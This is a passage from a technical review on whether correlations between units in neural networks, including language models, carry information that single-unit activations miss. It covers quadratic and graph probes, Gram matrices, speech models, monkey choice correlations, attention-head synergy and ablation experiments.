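Adding one product raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points. This gain does come from a correlation that changes with the property. If we write plural as +1 and singular as −1, the product of the subject's and verb's numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. The two words' number scores are therefore positively correlated among agreeing pairs and negatively correlated among mismatched pairs, like the counts under stimuli A and B.

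However, the researchers created that correlation. To stop the probes from recognising individual sentences, they took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so no activation vector could have encoded whether they agreed. The experiment shows that a probe can compare the grammatical number of two words when the model represents each separately. It does not show that the model stores agreement in correlations between its units.

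The linear probe may do better than chance because singular and plural words aren't equally common. If they were, a linear probe that used only each word's grammatical number would perform at chance. But if about 63% of subjects and 63% of verbs were singular, most agreeing pairs would be two singulars, and counting the plurals in each pair would give an AUROC of about 0.75.

Flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain from one product. The full quadratic probe can represent everything the one-product probe can, but it did worse. It weights 1,830 squares and products but had only 4,000 training pairs, on which its AUROC was at least 0.995. The one-product probe has 184 parameters and performed almost as well on new pairs as on its training pairs. The comparison doesn't include a neural network of the same size.

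When the probes used the raw activations of the two words, the gain was much smaller, with multiplied activations raising AUROC by 2.6 to 8.7 points over a linear probe. The larger gain therefore depends on the 30 earlier probes, which had already been trained on human labels to find the directions for grammatical number. In a related test on the largest model, a fixed rule based on the earlier probes' outputs reached 80.5% accuracy with no training on agreement. A quadratic probe trained on the number scores reached 86.3%.

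Another of Lee and Kondor's experiments compares squares with products, using five tasks and 29 combinations of the smallest model's coordinates. Average AUROC was 0.969 for a linear probe, 0.978 for one that added only squares, and 0.985 for a full quadratic probe. Adding squares alone gave more than half of the full probe's gain, but the result doesn't show how much came from the original coordinates' variances. The researchers mixed the coordinates at random 20 times and retrained the probes each time, so each square contained products of the original coordinates. The experiment also included a neural network with a matched number of parameters, but it is a poor control because its results varied so much between runs (average 0.848, standard deviation 0.252).

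### Where pairs add little

For many properties, a linear probe is enough. When Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell whether a single word was singular or plural, the linear probe's accuracy in the smallest model was 91.9% and the full quadratic probe's was 91.7%. In the two larger models, the quadratic probe had too many parameters to train with the available computing power. A smaller version that first reduced the activations to 64 dimensions did worse than the linear probe.

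Pairs also added little for combinations such as "a singular noun that is the subject". Adding second-degree terms to the 30 probes' scores raised AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and third-degree terms added at most another 0.1. A linear probe can handle this kind of task by adding up the evidence for each part and requiring a high total.

Products help most when the answer depends on whether two things match, because a weighted sum can't capture that. For example, a safety monitor might flag a conversation if the model either answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Lee and Kondor gave a linear probe one score for the risk of the request and another for refusal in the response, and its AUROC was 0.906. Adding the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976.

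### When the probe does the work

When a probe detects whether two properties match, it is also hard to tell what the network has computed. Lee and Kondor gave two Pythia models statements of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained linear probes to read each of the three facts from the last token. They then trained polynomial probes on the linear probes' outputs to tell whether the number of true facts was odd. On this second task, linear probes did no better than chance and second-degree probes reached at most 0.68, but third-degree probes reached at least 0.999 at every layer tested.

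The model only has to keep track of the three facts, because the probe can work out from them whether the number is odd. This is an example of a common objection to flexible probes, that a high score may show that the probe has learned the task even if the network doesn't represent the answer.

The objection that the probe does some of the computation doesn't matter if we only want to know whether single-unit scores underestimate the information in the activations. No probe can reliably predict a property of new inputs unless the activations contain information about it. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar argument for using the most complex probe.

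But the same reasoning applies to the original text, which usually contains at least as much information as the activations. Lee and Kondor trained a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in a prompt. On ToxicChat, its AUROC was 0.90 for detecting toxic prompts and 0.98 for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A flexible probe may therefore detect harmful requests by using information about particular words in the activations, even if the network has no general representation of harm.

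Durrani and colleagues ran a common check, testing whether the same probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words. Neither Stańczak and colleagues nor Oldfield and colleagues report this check, and Lee and Kondor's agreement comparison doesn't include it.

A control with random labels would detect memorisation, but it wouldn't detect a probe that computes a simple match itself. The one-product probe has 184 parameters, too few to memorise arbitrary labels for thousands of pairs, but it can easily compare two number scores.

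A better control would test for a match between two features that the network has no reason to compare, such as whether a sentence has both a plural subject and an even number of words, or neither. Each feature would have to be as easy to read on its own as the subject's or verb's number. If a quadratic probe did equally well on this control and on real agreement within a sentence, its success on agreement would be only weak evidence that the network had computed agreement. If the network does compute agreement, a later layer may turn the match into a difference in mean activations, which a linear probe could read without multiplying activations together.

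## Do correlations across the tokens of a text carry information that average activations lack?

The correlations discussed so far were measured across many inputs, but two units can also be correlated across the tokens of a single text. Suppose that unit 1 is active on tokens inside quotation marks, unit 2 is active on tokens in past-tense sentences, and each is active on half the tokens. In a novel with past-tense narration and present-tense dialogue, they are never active on the same token, so their correlation is −1. In an article with present-tense commentary and past-tense quotes from witnesses, they are active on exactly the same tokens, so their correlation is +1. Each unit has the same average and spread in both texts.

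A nuisance correlation is a property of a class of inputs. A single input gives only one pair of activations from which to estimate it, but a text of several hundred tokens gives several hundred pairs. In the A/B example, the stimulus could be identified from one trial about 80% of the time. Summing the products of the two deviations over ten independent trials would raise this to 99.9%. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so reaching that accuracy would take more than ten tokens, but a researcher can still estimate the correlation from one text and give it to a probe as an input. Even a linear probe then uses products of activations, because the correlation is computed from them.

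The correlation between two units across texts can differ from their correlation across the tokens within a text. If both units' average activations depend on a text's topic, those averages will be correlated across texts even if the units fluctuate independently within each text.

It also matters whether a probe averages before or after multiplying. Oldfield and colleagues averaged each coordinate over the tokens first. In the example above, if an active unit has an activation of 1 and an inactive one 0, averaging first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both texts. Multiplying at each token and then averaging gives 0 for the novel and 0.5 for the article.

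### Textures in image networks

Researchers first made wide use of this kind of correlation with images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. Two channels can be correlated across positions just as two units can be correlated across tokens.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used such relations to describe visual textures. They passed an image through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and computed a Gram matrix for each layer:

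Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. The sum records which features occur together but not where they occur. Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the original texture. When they matched all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original. They later used the same matrices to transfer artistic style from one picture to another. The 2026 study *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* still uses Gram matrices to compare how different networks represent texture.

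A Gram matrix reflects channel averages as well as correlations, because it is computed without subtracting the averages. Dividing an entry by the number of positions gives the covariance of the two channels plus the product of their averages. Matching only 1,024 channel averages from five layers produced what Gatys and colleagues call "interesting textures". The Gram matrices for the same layers have about 177,000 distinct entries.

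Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise objects from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the original network, so the matrix keeps most of the information about objects. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only channel averages, so it's unclear how much of that information comes from correlations.

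A Gram matrix can also be useful when the network has learned nothing. Gatys and colleagues failed to produce textures from VGG-19 with random weights, but *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) succeeded with a single layer of untrained filters. Correlations across positions can describe an image in detail just because the image passed through enough different filters.

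### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to text, in a method they call graph probing. They run a language model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record every residual-stream coordinate at one layer. For each pair of coordinates, they compute the correlation over the tokens:

aᵢⱼ = Σₜ (hᵢₜ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼₜ − h̄ⱼ) / √[Σₜ (hᵢₜ − h̄ᵢ)² × Σₜ (hⱼₜ − h̄ⱼ)²]

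Here hᵢₜ is the activation of unit i at token t, and h̄ᵢ is its average over the text. Unlike a Gram matrix, the correlation removes each unit's average and spread. Zheng and colleagues treat the units as nodes in a graph and the correlations as the strengths of the connections between them. Neuroscientists build networks of brain regions from scans in the same way.

The probe predicts the model's perplexity on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of about 10,000 texts for each model and tested them on the rest. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

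The first version of the paper used graph neural networks as probes, which reached an R² of 0.85 for GPT-2 and about 0.89 for small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Correlations were predictive at every layer of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and most predictive in the middle layers. For models with 2.8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers kept only the strongest 1 to 10% of connections to save computation, and R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.92.

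A revision in January 2026 added a comparison with activations. For GPT-2, a linear probe on the correlations reached an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.40 for a linear probe on activations. The gap was smaller when the probes predicted facts about space and time. In another test, linear probes used either activations or correlations from Qwen2.5-0.5B to identify which of ten academic subjects a question came from. The correlation probe did better by 9.39% on average.

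Most of the correlation pattern is the same for every text. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the correlation matrices for each subject, the matrices for every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. The correlations were above 0.98 among maths, physics and engineering, and below 0.95 between those subjects and law. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find groups of units that vary together. Some groups in GPT-2 recurred in news, encyclopedia articles, maths problems and computer code. A probe can't use this shared pattern to tell texts apart, so it must be using fairly small departures from it.

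The strongest 1% of connections were also enough for a useful prediction, with R² staying above 0.6. In a layer of 768 units, 1% of the pairs is still about 2,900 correlations, nearly four times the number of units. The strongest pairs can also differ from text to text, in which case knowing which pairs were kept provides information too.

### What the activation baseline leaves out

The gap between 0.85 and 0.40 suggests that unit-by-unit measurements miss something, but how strongly depends on what the activation probe received. Zheng and colleagues label this baseline "average activation" but don't say how they took the average. Their baseline for a separate task, detecting false statements by the model, uses the last token. If they averaged over tokens here, as the label suggests, the activation probe for GPT-2 received 768 numbers per text. The correlation matrix has about 590,000 entries,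 which contain 294,528 distinct correlations.

The researchers tested both probes on new texts, so size is only part of the problem. Averaging also removes all the variation over time, so the activation probe can't use it. The comparison may therefore show that variation matters, whether or not correlations do.

For example, suppose that every unit's activation is a shared signal of strength g plus private variation of its own:

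hᵢₜ = g zₜ + ξᵢₜ

Both z and ξᵢ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If g is 1 in one text and 2 in another, the correlation between any two units rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while all the averages stay at 0. A probe on correlations would then easily outperform a probe on averages. But each unit's variance also rises, from 2 to 5, so a single unit is enough to tell the texts apart. As with the electric fish, a change in correlation can accompany a change that can also be detected in single units.

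Perplexity may be especially hard to predict from average activations. Its logarithm is the model's average prediction loss per token. If the loss at each token were a weighted sum of that token's activations, average activations would predict the average loss perfectly, but they can't if the relation is curved. For example, if the loss equals the square of one unit's activation, texts with activations of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 4, 0, 4 have the same average activation but average losses of 4 and 8. A probe given this unit's activation at each token would make no errors.

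How much averaging loses also depends on the model. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often two texts have similar average activations but different covariance matrices. Their score is

(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

where d_μ is the distance between the averages and d_Σ the distance between the covariance matrices, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT. It was only 0.018 for GTE, a version of BERT that its developers had further trained to produce a useful summary of each text. Most of the other models trained for this purpose also scored lower than the models they came from, though one scored higher. Language models like GPT-2 don't receive that training, so there is less reason to expect their averages to be good summaries. The score uses the whole covariance matrix, however, and so doesn't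 separate changes in correlation from changes in variance.

### Arbitrary axes and untrained networks

Graph probing uses residual-stream coordinates, and the architecture doesn't fix their axes. For stimuli A and B, replacing the two counts with their sum and difference turned a changing correlation into a changing spread. The same step can also turn a changing spread into a changing correlation. Some of the information that graph probing gets from correlations may therefore be found in single units along other axes.

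Repeating the comparison on randomly rotated coordinates would show how much the result depends on the original coordinates. If correlations did just as well after rotation, the success of graph probing would be weak evidence that particular units are meaningfully connected.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) computes the covariance between pairs of tokens over all the units, instead of between pairs of units over all the tokens. Rotating the axes of the activation space doesn't change the resulting matrix, but the matrix can't show which units are involved.

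Zheng and colleagues could already predict perplexity from the correlations to some extent after only eight steps of training, which raises the question of whether the correlations reflect the model or the text. At that point, Pythia-160M had an average perplexity of about 43,000, close to that of guessing at random from its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. By the end of training, its perplexity was 21. They suggest that models may first form an informative pattern of correlations and then build on it to learn to predict text.

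The random filters that reproduced textures suggest a simpler explanation. Even an untrained network tends to give similar activations to repeated words, so its correlations will depend on which words a text contains and how often they recur. Word choice and repetition also affect how predictable the text is. A probe trained on word counts, or on correlations from a network with random weights, would show how much of the prediction these two features explain.

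### Speech models and the missing variance control

Research on speech comes closer to the comparison that graph probing lacks. Speech models such as HuBERT and WavLM turn a recording into about 50 activation vectors per second. In *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations*, Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues (2022) kept these models frozen and trained classifiers on three summaries of each recording: averages over time, averages with standard deviations, and correlations. One task was to identify which of 1,251 people was speaking.

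*Speech-based emotion recognition with self-supervised models using attentive channel-wise correlations* (Kakouros, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2022) compared the same summaries by training a classifier to label recordings of actors as angry, happy, sad or neutral. The table gives the accuracy on each task.

| Task and model | Averages | Averages and standard deviations | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
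| Speaker, HuBERT | 89.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| Speaker, WavLM | 93.0% | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| Emotion, HuBERT | 65.7% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| Emotion, WavLM | 69.4% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| Emotion, wav2vec 2.0 | 66.9% | 69.9% | 68.4% |

For emotion, correlations beat averages by 1.6 to 4.1 points, but standard deviations give about the same improvement. The remaining differences are no larger than the variation between test sessions, so the improvement over averages isn't good evidence for information in the relations between units.

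Correlations distinguish speakers better than averages and standard deviations combined, with roughly half the error rate. *Speaker embeddings by modeling channel-wise correlations* (2021) similarly reports that converting Gram matrices to correlation matrices made speakers easier to tell apart, even though the conversion discards each channel's spread.

The speaker result is stronger than a comparison of raw units would be. Before summarising a recording, the classifier reduces the activations to 256 weighted sums, which it learns during training. The variance of a weighted sum depends on the covariances between its units, so the standard deviations in the table already contain some pairwise information, and correlations still add to it. But 256 sums have 32,640 correlations and only 512 averages and standard deviations, so part of the gain may come from the classifier's greater flexibility.

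Kakouros and colleagues got better results on emotion, up to 75.6% with WavLM, by giving some moments in a recording more weight when computing the correlations. They didn't apply the same weighting to the averages and standard deviations, so the improvement may come from picking out the most emotional moments.

### A fairer test on text

A similar test on language models could start by adding each unit's variance to the average-activation baseline. To check whether single units carry information beyond their average and variance, a researcher could apply a small neural network to each unit's activation at every token, average the outputs over the text, and give the probe those averages. This would detect any change in a unit's distribution without using relations between units.

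A researcher can also run the shuffle test within each text, permuting each unit's activations independently among the text's tokens instead of among inputs of the same class. The researcher then trains a probe on all the units at every token, once with the original activations and once with the shuffled ones. If the probe predicts perplexity equally well from both, the advantage of correlations over averages doesn't depend on information carried only by the relations between units.

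The probe also needs to be small enough to train on a few thousand texts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe a suitable design, which they use alongside other probes to estimate whether a language model's forecasts are correct. If X is the table of activations, with one row for each of N tokens, their covariance probe computes

(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

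The probe learns two sets, L and R, each containing k weighted sums of the units. At each token, it multiplies every sum in L by every sum in R. It then averages the products over the text and feeds the resulting k² numbers to a linear readout. With 768 units and k = 16, the probe has about 25,000 weights, whereas a probe with a separate weight for every correlation would have 294,528.

This design doesn't subtract the averages, so it mixes averages, variances and correlations, much as a Gram matrix does. First standardising each unit within each text to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 would leave the probe with only the correlations.

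## Does the network use information held in correlations?

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which later layers may not use. For example, Marks and Tegmark's two probe directions were about equally accurate but differed about sixfold in their effect on the model's answers.

### Encoded information and used information

Researchers commonly used a probe to rank a model's individual units, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe worked with only the top units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with this method. The result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking, and it measures what the activations encode, whether or not the model uses it.

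They compared three rankings of the 768 residual-stream coordinates in multilingual BERT, over 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe. The second used Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' Gaussian probe, which can select a coordinate because its correlation with another coordinate changes with the value of the property. The third used no probe and ranked coordinates by how much their mean activation differed between values of the property.

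To deal with the first pitfall, they tried each ranking with both probes. In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with randomly chosen coordinates, or even the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with the coordinates it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe was also more prone to memorising words. But its ranking had some merit, because with small sets of coordinates the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own.

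To find out what the model uses, they changed the selected coordinates and checked which word the model then predicted. Setting coordinates to zero revealed little. In most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of them without affecting the output, and zeroing 600 or more mostly produced meaningless punctuation. Shifting each coordinate towards its mean for another value of the property worked better, with larger shifts for higher-ranked coordinates. A shift succeeded if it changed only the property, for example by turning "makes" into "made". The table gives the success rate in the last layer once shifting more coordinates stopped helping, with the number of coordinates shifted in brackets.

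| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking did well in probing but poorly here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a network encodes overlaps with the information it uses but isn't the same.

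The experiment is good evidence that the model uses differences in means, but it couldn't have detected the use of changing correlations. The size of each shift depends on the difference in means, so the third ranking selects exactly the coordinates that the intervention moves furthest. If a coordinate's correlations change with tense but its mean doesn't, the intervention doesn't move it at all.

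### How choices reveal what a brain uses

Neuroscientists can test whether an animal uses the information in certain neurons without changing their activity. If the animal bases its decisions on those neurons, random fluctuations in their activity should influence its decisions. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* calculates how strong this link should be if the animal uses its information optimally, both for single responses and for products of responses.

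Suppose that the animal's estimate of the stimulus is a weighted sum of responses, ŝ = wᵀr plus a constant. The choice correlation of neuron k is the correlation between its response and that estimate while the stimulus stays fixed. With Q as the covariance matrix of the responses,

Cₖ = Corr(rₖ, ŝ | s) = (Qw)ₖ / √(Qₖₖ × wᵀQw)

The best weights are proportional to Q⁻¹f′, where f′ contains the slopes of the tuning curves. Multiplying them by Q cancels the inverse and leaves f′, the same step that Haufe and colleagues use to interpret a probe's weights. The term wᵀQw becomes f′ᵀQ⁻¹f′, which is the linear Fisher information J. Therefore

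Cₖ = f′ₖ / √(Qₖₖ J)

If decoding is optimal, the size of neuron k's choice correlation is √(Jₖ/J), where Jₖ is the neuron's separate score. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average responses to two stimuli, measured in standard deviations. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so √(Jₖ/J) equals the neuron's d′ divided by the animal's d′.

The earlier pair, with slopes (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.6, has an information of 1.56. If the animal uses the best readout, the first neuron's choice correlation should therefore be √(1/1.56) = 0.8. The second neuron's should be zero, even though its weight is −0.6. If the animal ignored the correlation and used only the first neuron, the second neuron would have a choice correlation of 0.6, because it shares noise with the first. An experimenter could therefore detect the failure to use the correlation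 without estimating the readout weights.

The same algebra works for nonlinear readouts if we extend the list of responses to include their squares and products, and replace f′ and Q with the slopes and covariances of the items on the longer list. The choice correlation of a product rᵢrⱼ should then equal the product's d′ divided by the animal's d′. In the pure correlation code at ρ = 0.6, the product alone recovers 22% of the information, so its choice correlation should be √0.22, or about 0.47. The single responses and the squares should each have a choice correlation of zero.

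If a large population of neurons gets its input from a smaller one, many products of two neurons' responses carry the same information. Each product can then have a d′ that is a sizeable fraction of the animal's, and its correlation with the animal's choice can be large enough to detect. Without this redundancy, each of the roughly N²/2 products in a population of N neurons might have only a tiny share of the information and an undetectable choice correlation. The redundancy also makes the result harder to interpret, because a product that the brain never computes can still correlate with the choice if it fluctuates with products that the brain does use.

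### Gratings from wide and narrow distributions

The paper applies this test to recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a drifting striped pattern whose orientation was drawn from either a narrow or a wide distribution around the same average. It then looked at one of two targets to report which distribution it thought had been used. Orientation itself was a nuisance variable. The best strategy was to answer "wide" if the orientation was far enough from the average in either direction, which amounts to squaring the deviation and comparing it with a threshold. A weighted sum of V1 responses can estimate orientation, and squaring that estimate produces squares of individual responses and products of pairs of responses.

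The researchers predicted each choice correlation from how well the single response, square or product distinguished the two distributions, then compared the prediction with the measured value. For the squares and products, they first subtracted the part of each response that a linear estimate could predict. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured values, before and after shuffling responses between trials with the same distribution and choice but different orientations.

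| Response pattern | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 | Monkey 1, shuffled | Monkey 2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Squares | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Products | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

More informative products correlated more strongly with the monkeys' choices. The slope of measured against predicted values estimates how efficiently the brain decodes its information, where 1 is optimal. The slope was 0.96 for monkey 2 and 0.75 for monkey 1. Monkey 2 was right on 76% of trials, while an ideal observer would be right on 82%. Since its slope was close to 1, it seems to have lost information before or within V1 rather than afterwards. Monkey 1 was right on 74% of trials, and some of its loss seems to have occurred after V1.

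Shuffling between trials with nearly the same orientation, which removes only noise correlations, left the relationship intact. The useful products therefore came from variation in orientation, not from noise shared between neurons. The paper finds no evidence that the monkeys made optimal use of noise correlations that change with the stimulus. (The squares lost their relationship in the other shuffle even though shuffling preserves each neuron's own responses, probably because the linear estimate subtracted from them depends on all the neurons.)

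The result supports the idea that monkeys use information in the squares and products of V1 responses, but it doesn't show that later neurons multiply these particular responses. Orientation affected both the products and the choices, so any circuit that responded to the distance from the average orientation could produce a similar match. The theory allows for this, and in one simulation a small ReLU network decoded artificial responses without explicitly multiplying anything. The test using squares and products still correctly showed that the network's decoding was near-optimal.

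### Could the same test work on a network?

A researcher could use a network's output in place of the animal's choice. For example, we could ask a language model whether the verb in a sentence agrees with its subject, and take the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". Among sentences where the verb agrees, this difference varies with vocabulary, length and other nuisance variables. If the product of two units has a d′ of 0.5 and the output has a d′ of 2, the product and the output should have a correlation of 0.25 across these sentences if the network uses the information optimally.

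This test would be easier in some ways than it is in a brain. The researcher could record every unit on as many sentences as needed, and the output is a continuous number instead of a binary choice. In a brain, feedback from a decision to earlier areas can make decoding look optimal when it isn't. A transformer avoids this problem because its later layers can't affect its earlier ones while it processes a fixed text.

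The main difficulty is that the test assumes optimal decoding. A language model learns to predict text, so it may not make optimal use of a property that a researcher chose, and a mismatch wouldn't show that it ignores correlations. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* itself warns that the test is unlikely to be useful for tasks as complex as recognising objects, where most of the information lies in higher-order statistics. A match would be as ambiguous as it was in the monkeys. Since researchers can change a network's activations directly, most work on networks has done that instead.

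### Synergy between attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studied components larger than single units. Most were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In one model they were experts, which are alternative MLPs that the model chooses between for each token. Each model wrote 100-token responses to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to writing poems. At each token, the researchers reduced each component's output vector to one number, its length.

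For every pair of components, they then estimated how much information the two numbers at one token carry about the same two numbers at the next. They counted the part that requires both components at both tokens as synergy, and the part that each component provides separately at both tokens as redundancy. Unlike a probe, these scores don't measure information about a property of the input.

In Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, components in the middle layers tended to be synergistic, while those in the early and late layers tended to be redundant. In Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

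There were also three kinds of intervention:

- Switching off components in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of components reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random components. Adding it to the most redundant ones had the smallest effect.
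- Further training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the attention heads than when it updated a random or redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference.

These results suggest that the synergy score picks out components that matter to the model's performance. But switching off a head also removes whatever it contributes alone. Suppose a head provides one bit by itself and another only in combination with a second head. Switching it off destroys both bits, and we can't tell from the loss in performance which one the model was using. A head with no synergy could cause a similar loss if no other head carried its information.

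The heads' location is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model, so the experiments may partly show that middle layers matter more for these tasks. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of location.

The synergy scores also depend on the definition of redundancy. Subtracting the separate scores from the joint information gives only synergy minus redundancy, so overestimating redundancy raises synergy by the same amount. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use Williams and Beer's minimum-based definition, which can count different information as shared. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) note that such a minimum is standard for Gaussian variables but may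 overestimate redundancy for others. They add that no definition suits every purpose and that the language-model study covers only pairs. They still describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for tasks that combine information, but switching off whole heads can't establish this.

### Synergy in smaller networks

With small networks, researchers can choose a task that requires combining information. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some networks learned to copy one of two input bits, and others learned XOR. They scored each neuron's average synergy with the others in its layer, then removed neurons one at a time.

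Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues also trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dropout made the hidden layers more redundant. The copying networks could then lose more than half their neurons before performance suffered, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

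Proca and colleagues give three possible reasons for the greater damage. Synergistic neurons may carry more information in total, the task may need the particular information they carry together, or that information may be easier to destroy because losing any one neuron in a group is enough. Their experiments don't distinguish between these reasons, and only the second would show that the network depends on synergistic information because of what that information represents. The scores measure what pairs of neurons reveal about the next layer. As in the language-model study, they don't measure information about the input.

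*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) measures information about the label. It defines representational complexity as the average number of neurons one must read together to obtain a piece of that information. A value of 1 means that every piece can be obtained from a single neuron. In a layer of five neurons, the maximum is 5, which means that none of the information can be obtained without reading all five.

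In networks trained on MNIST digits, complexity fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it stayed level for about ten passes through the data before falling close to 1. Training therefore seems to move label information into a form readable from single neurons, much as a ReLU layer can turn a covariance into a mean. However, the result depends on the measure, since another measure showed no steady decline from layer to layer.

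This doesn't contradict the rise of synergy in Pythia, because Ehrlich and colleagues measured information about the correct label, while the Pythia study measured information about a pair's own future. Ehrlich and colleagues didn't intervene on the network, so their result concerns only the information it encodes.

Their method is practical for at most five neurons at a time, because the number of terms grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. They explain that choosing a few neurons from a larger layer misses information that requires more neurons than the sample contains, and can count information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone. The second problem could affect any study of pairs, including the one on attention heads.

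### Removing hub units

Zheng and colleagues, whose graph probes predicted perplexity from correlations between units, also tested whether strongly correlated units matter for the model's performance. They call a residual-stream coordinate a hub if it correlates strongly with many others. In the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, they set 1% of the coordinates to zero at every token and measured the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

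Removing random coordinates reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the strongest hubs reduced it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Removing the coordinates with the highest activations also reduced accuracy by at least 20%, but removing hubs reduced it more in all five models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 2.86% of its accuracy without the least connected 10% of its coordinates.

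Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models use the pattern of correlations. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that correlations help to locate important coordinates. Setting a hub to zero removes its average and its own variation as well as its correlations, and a coordinate might be a hub because it affects much of the network. Fixing each hub at its average instead would at least show how much of the damage comes from losing the average.

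The result is even weaker evidence about correlations that depend on the input. Of the 50 strongest hubs in the average correlation pattern, nearly 40 were hubs for every text the researchers tried, so their status as hubs can't carry information about which of those texts the model is reading.

### Changing correlations and nothing else

A cleaner intervention would change the correlations between units while keeping each unit's distribution the same within each class. Stimuli A and B provide a simple example. Let x and y be the deviations of the two counts from 10, and suppose that a network decides between A and B using the four ReLU neurons described earlier, whose combined output is

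|x + y| − |x − y|

A positive output means A. If we reverse the sign of y on every trial, the correlation changes from +0.8 to −0.8 under A and from −0.8 to +0.8 under B. Each count keeps its bell-shaped distribution around 10, but the output changes sign, so every answer flips. Setting y to zero would make the output zero on every trial. This would show that the network depends on the second unit, but not whether it depends on that unit's own value or on its relation to the first.

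In a real layer, we could shuffle the activations as in the shuffle test, but pass them to the network's later layers instead of a probe and check whether the network still gets the property right.

If performance falls, the network may be using a fixed correlation to cancel nuisance variation, or it may be reading a change in correlation. To separate these, we could give inputs of class A the correlations of class B while keeping A's means and variances:

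r* = μ_A + S_A R_B^½ R_A^−½ S_A⁻¹ (r − μ_A)

Here μ_A contains the class means, S_A the standard deviations, and R_A and R_B are the two correlation matrices. The earlier control that gave every class the same correlation matrix used the same kind of transformation. If the network then tends to answer B, it uses the correlations. If mixing the units changes their individual distributions, we can restore them by replacing each unit's new values with its original ones in the same rank order, though this slightly changes the correlations.

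Three studies use parts of this approach. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) changes the correlations among a classifier's inputs, while preserving each input's overall distribution, to find altered inputs that change the predicted class. Finding such inputs shows that a classifier's answer can depend on how inputs combine. But because the method searches for failures, it doesn't measure how much the classifier normally relies on correlations. It also changes the inputs rather than the hidden units.

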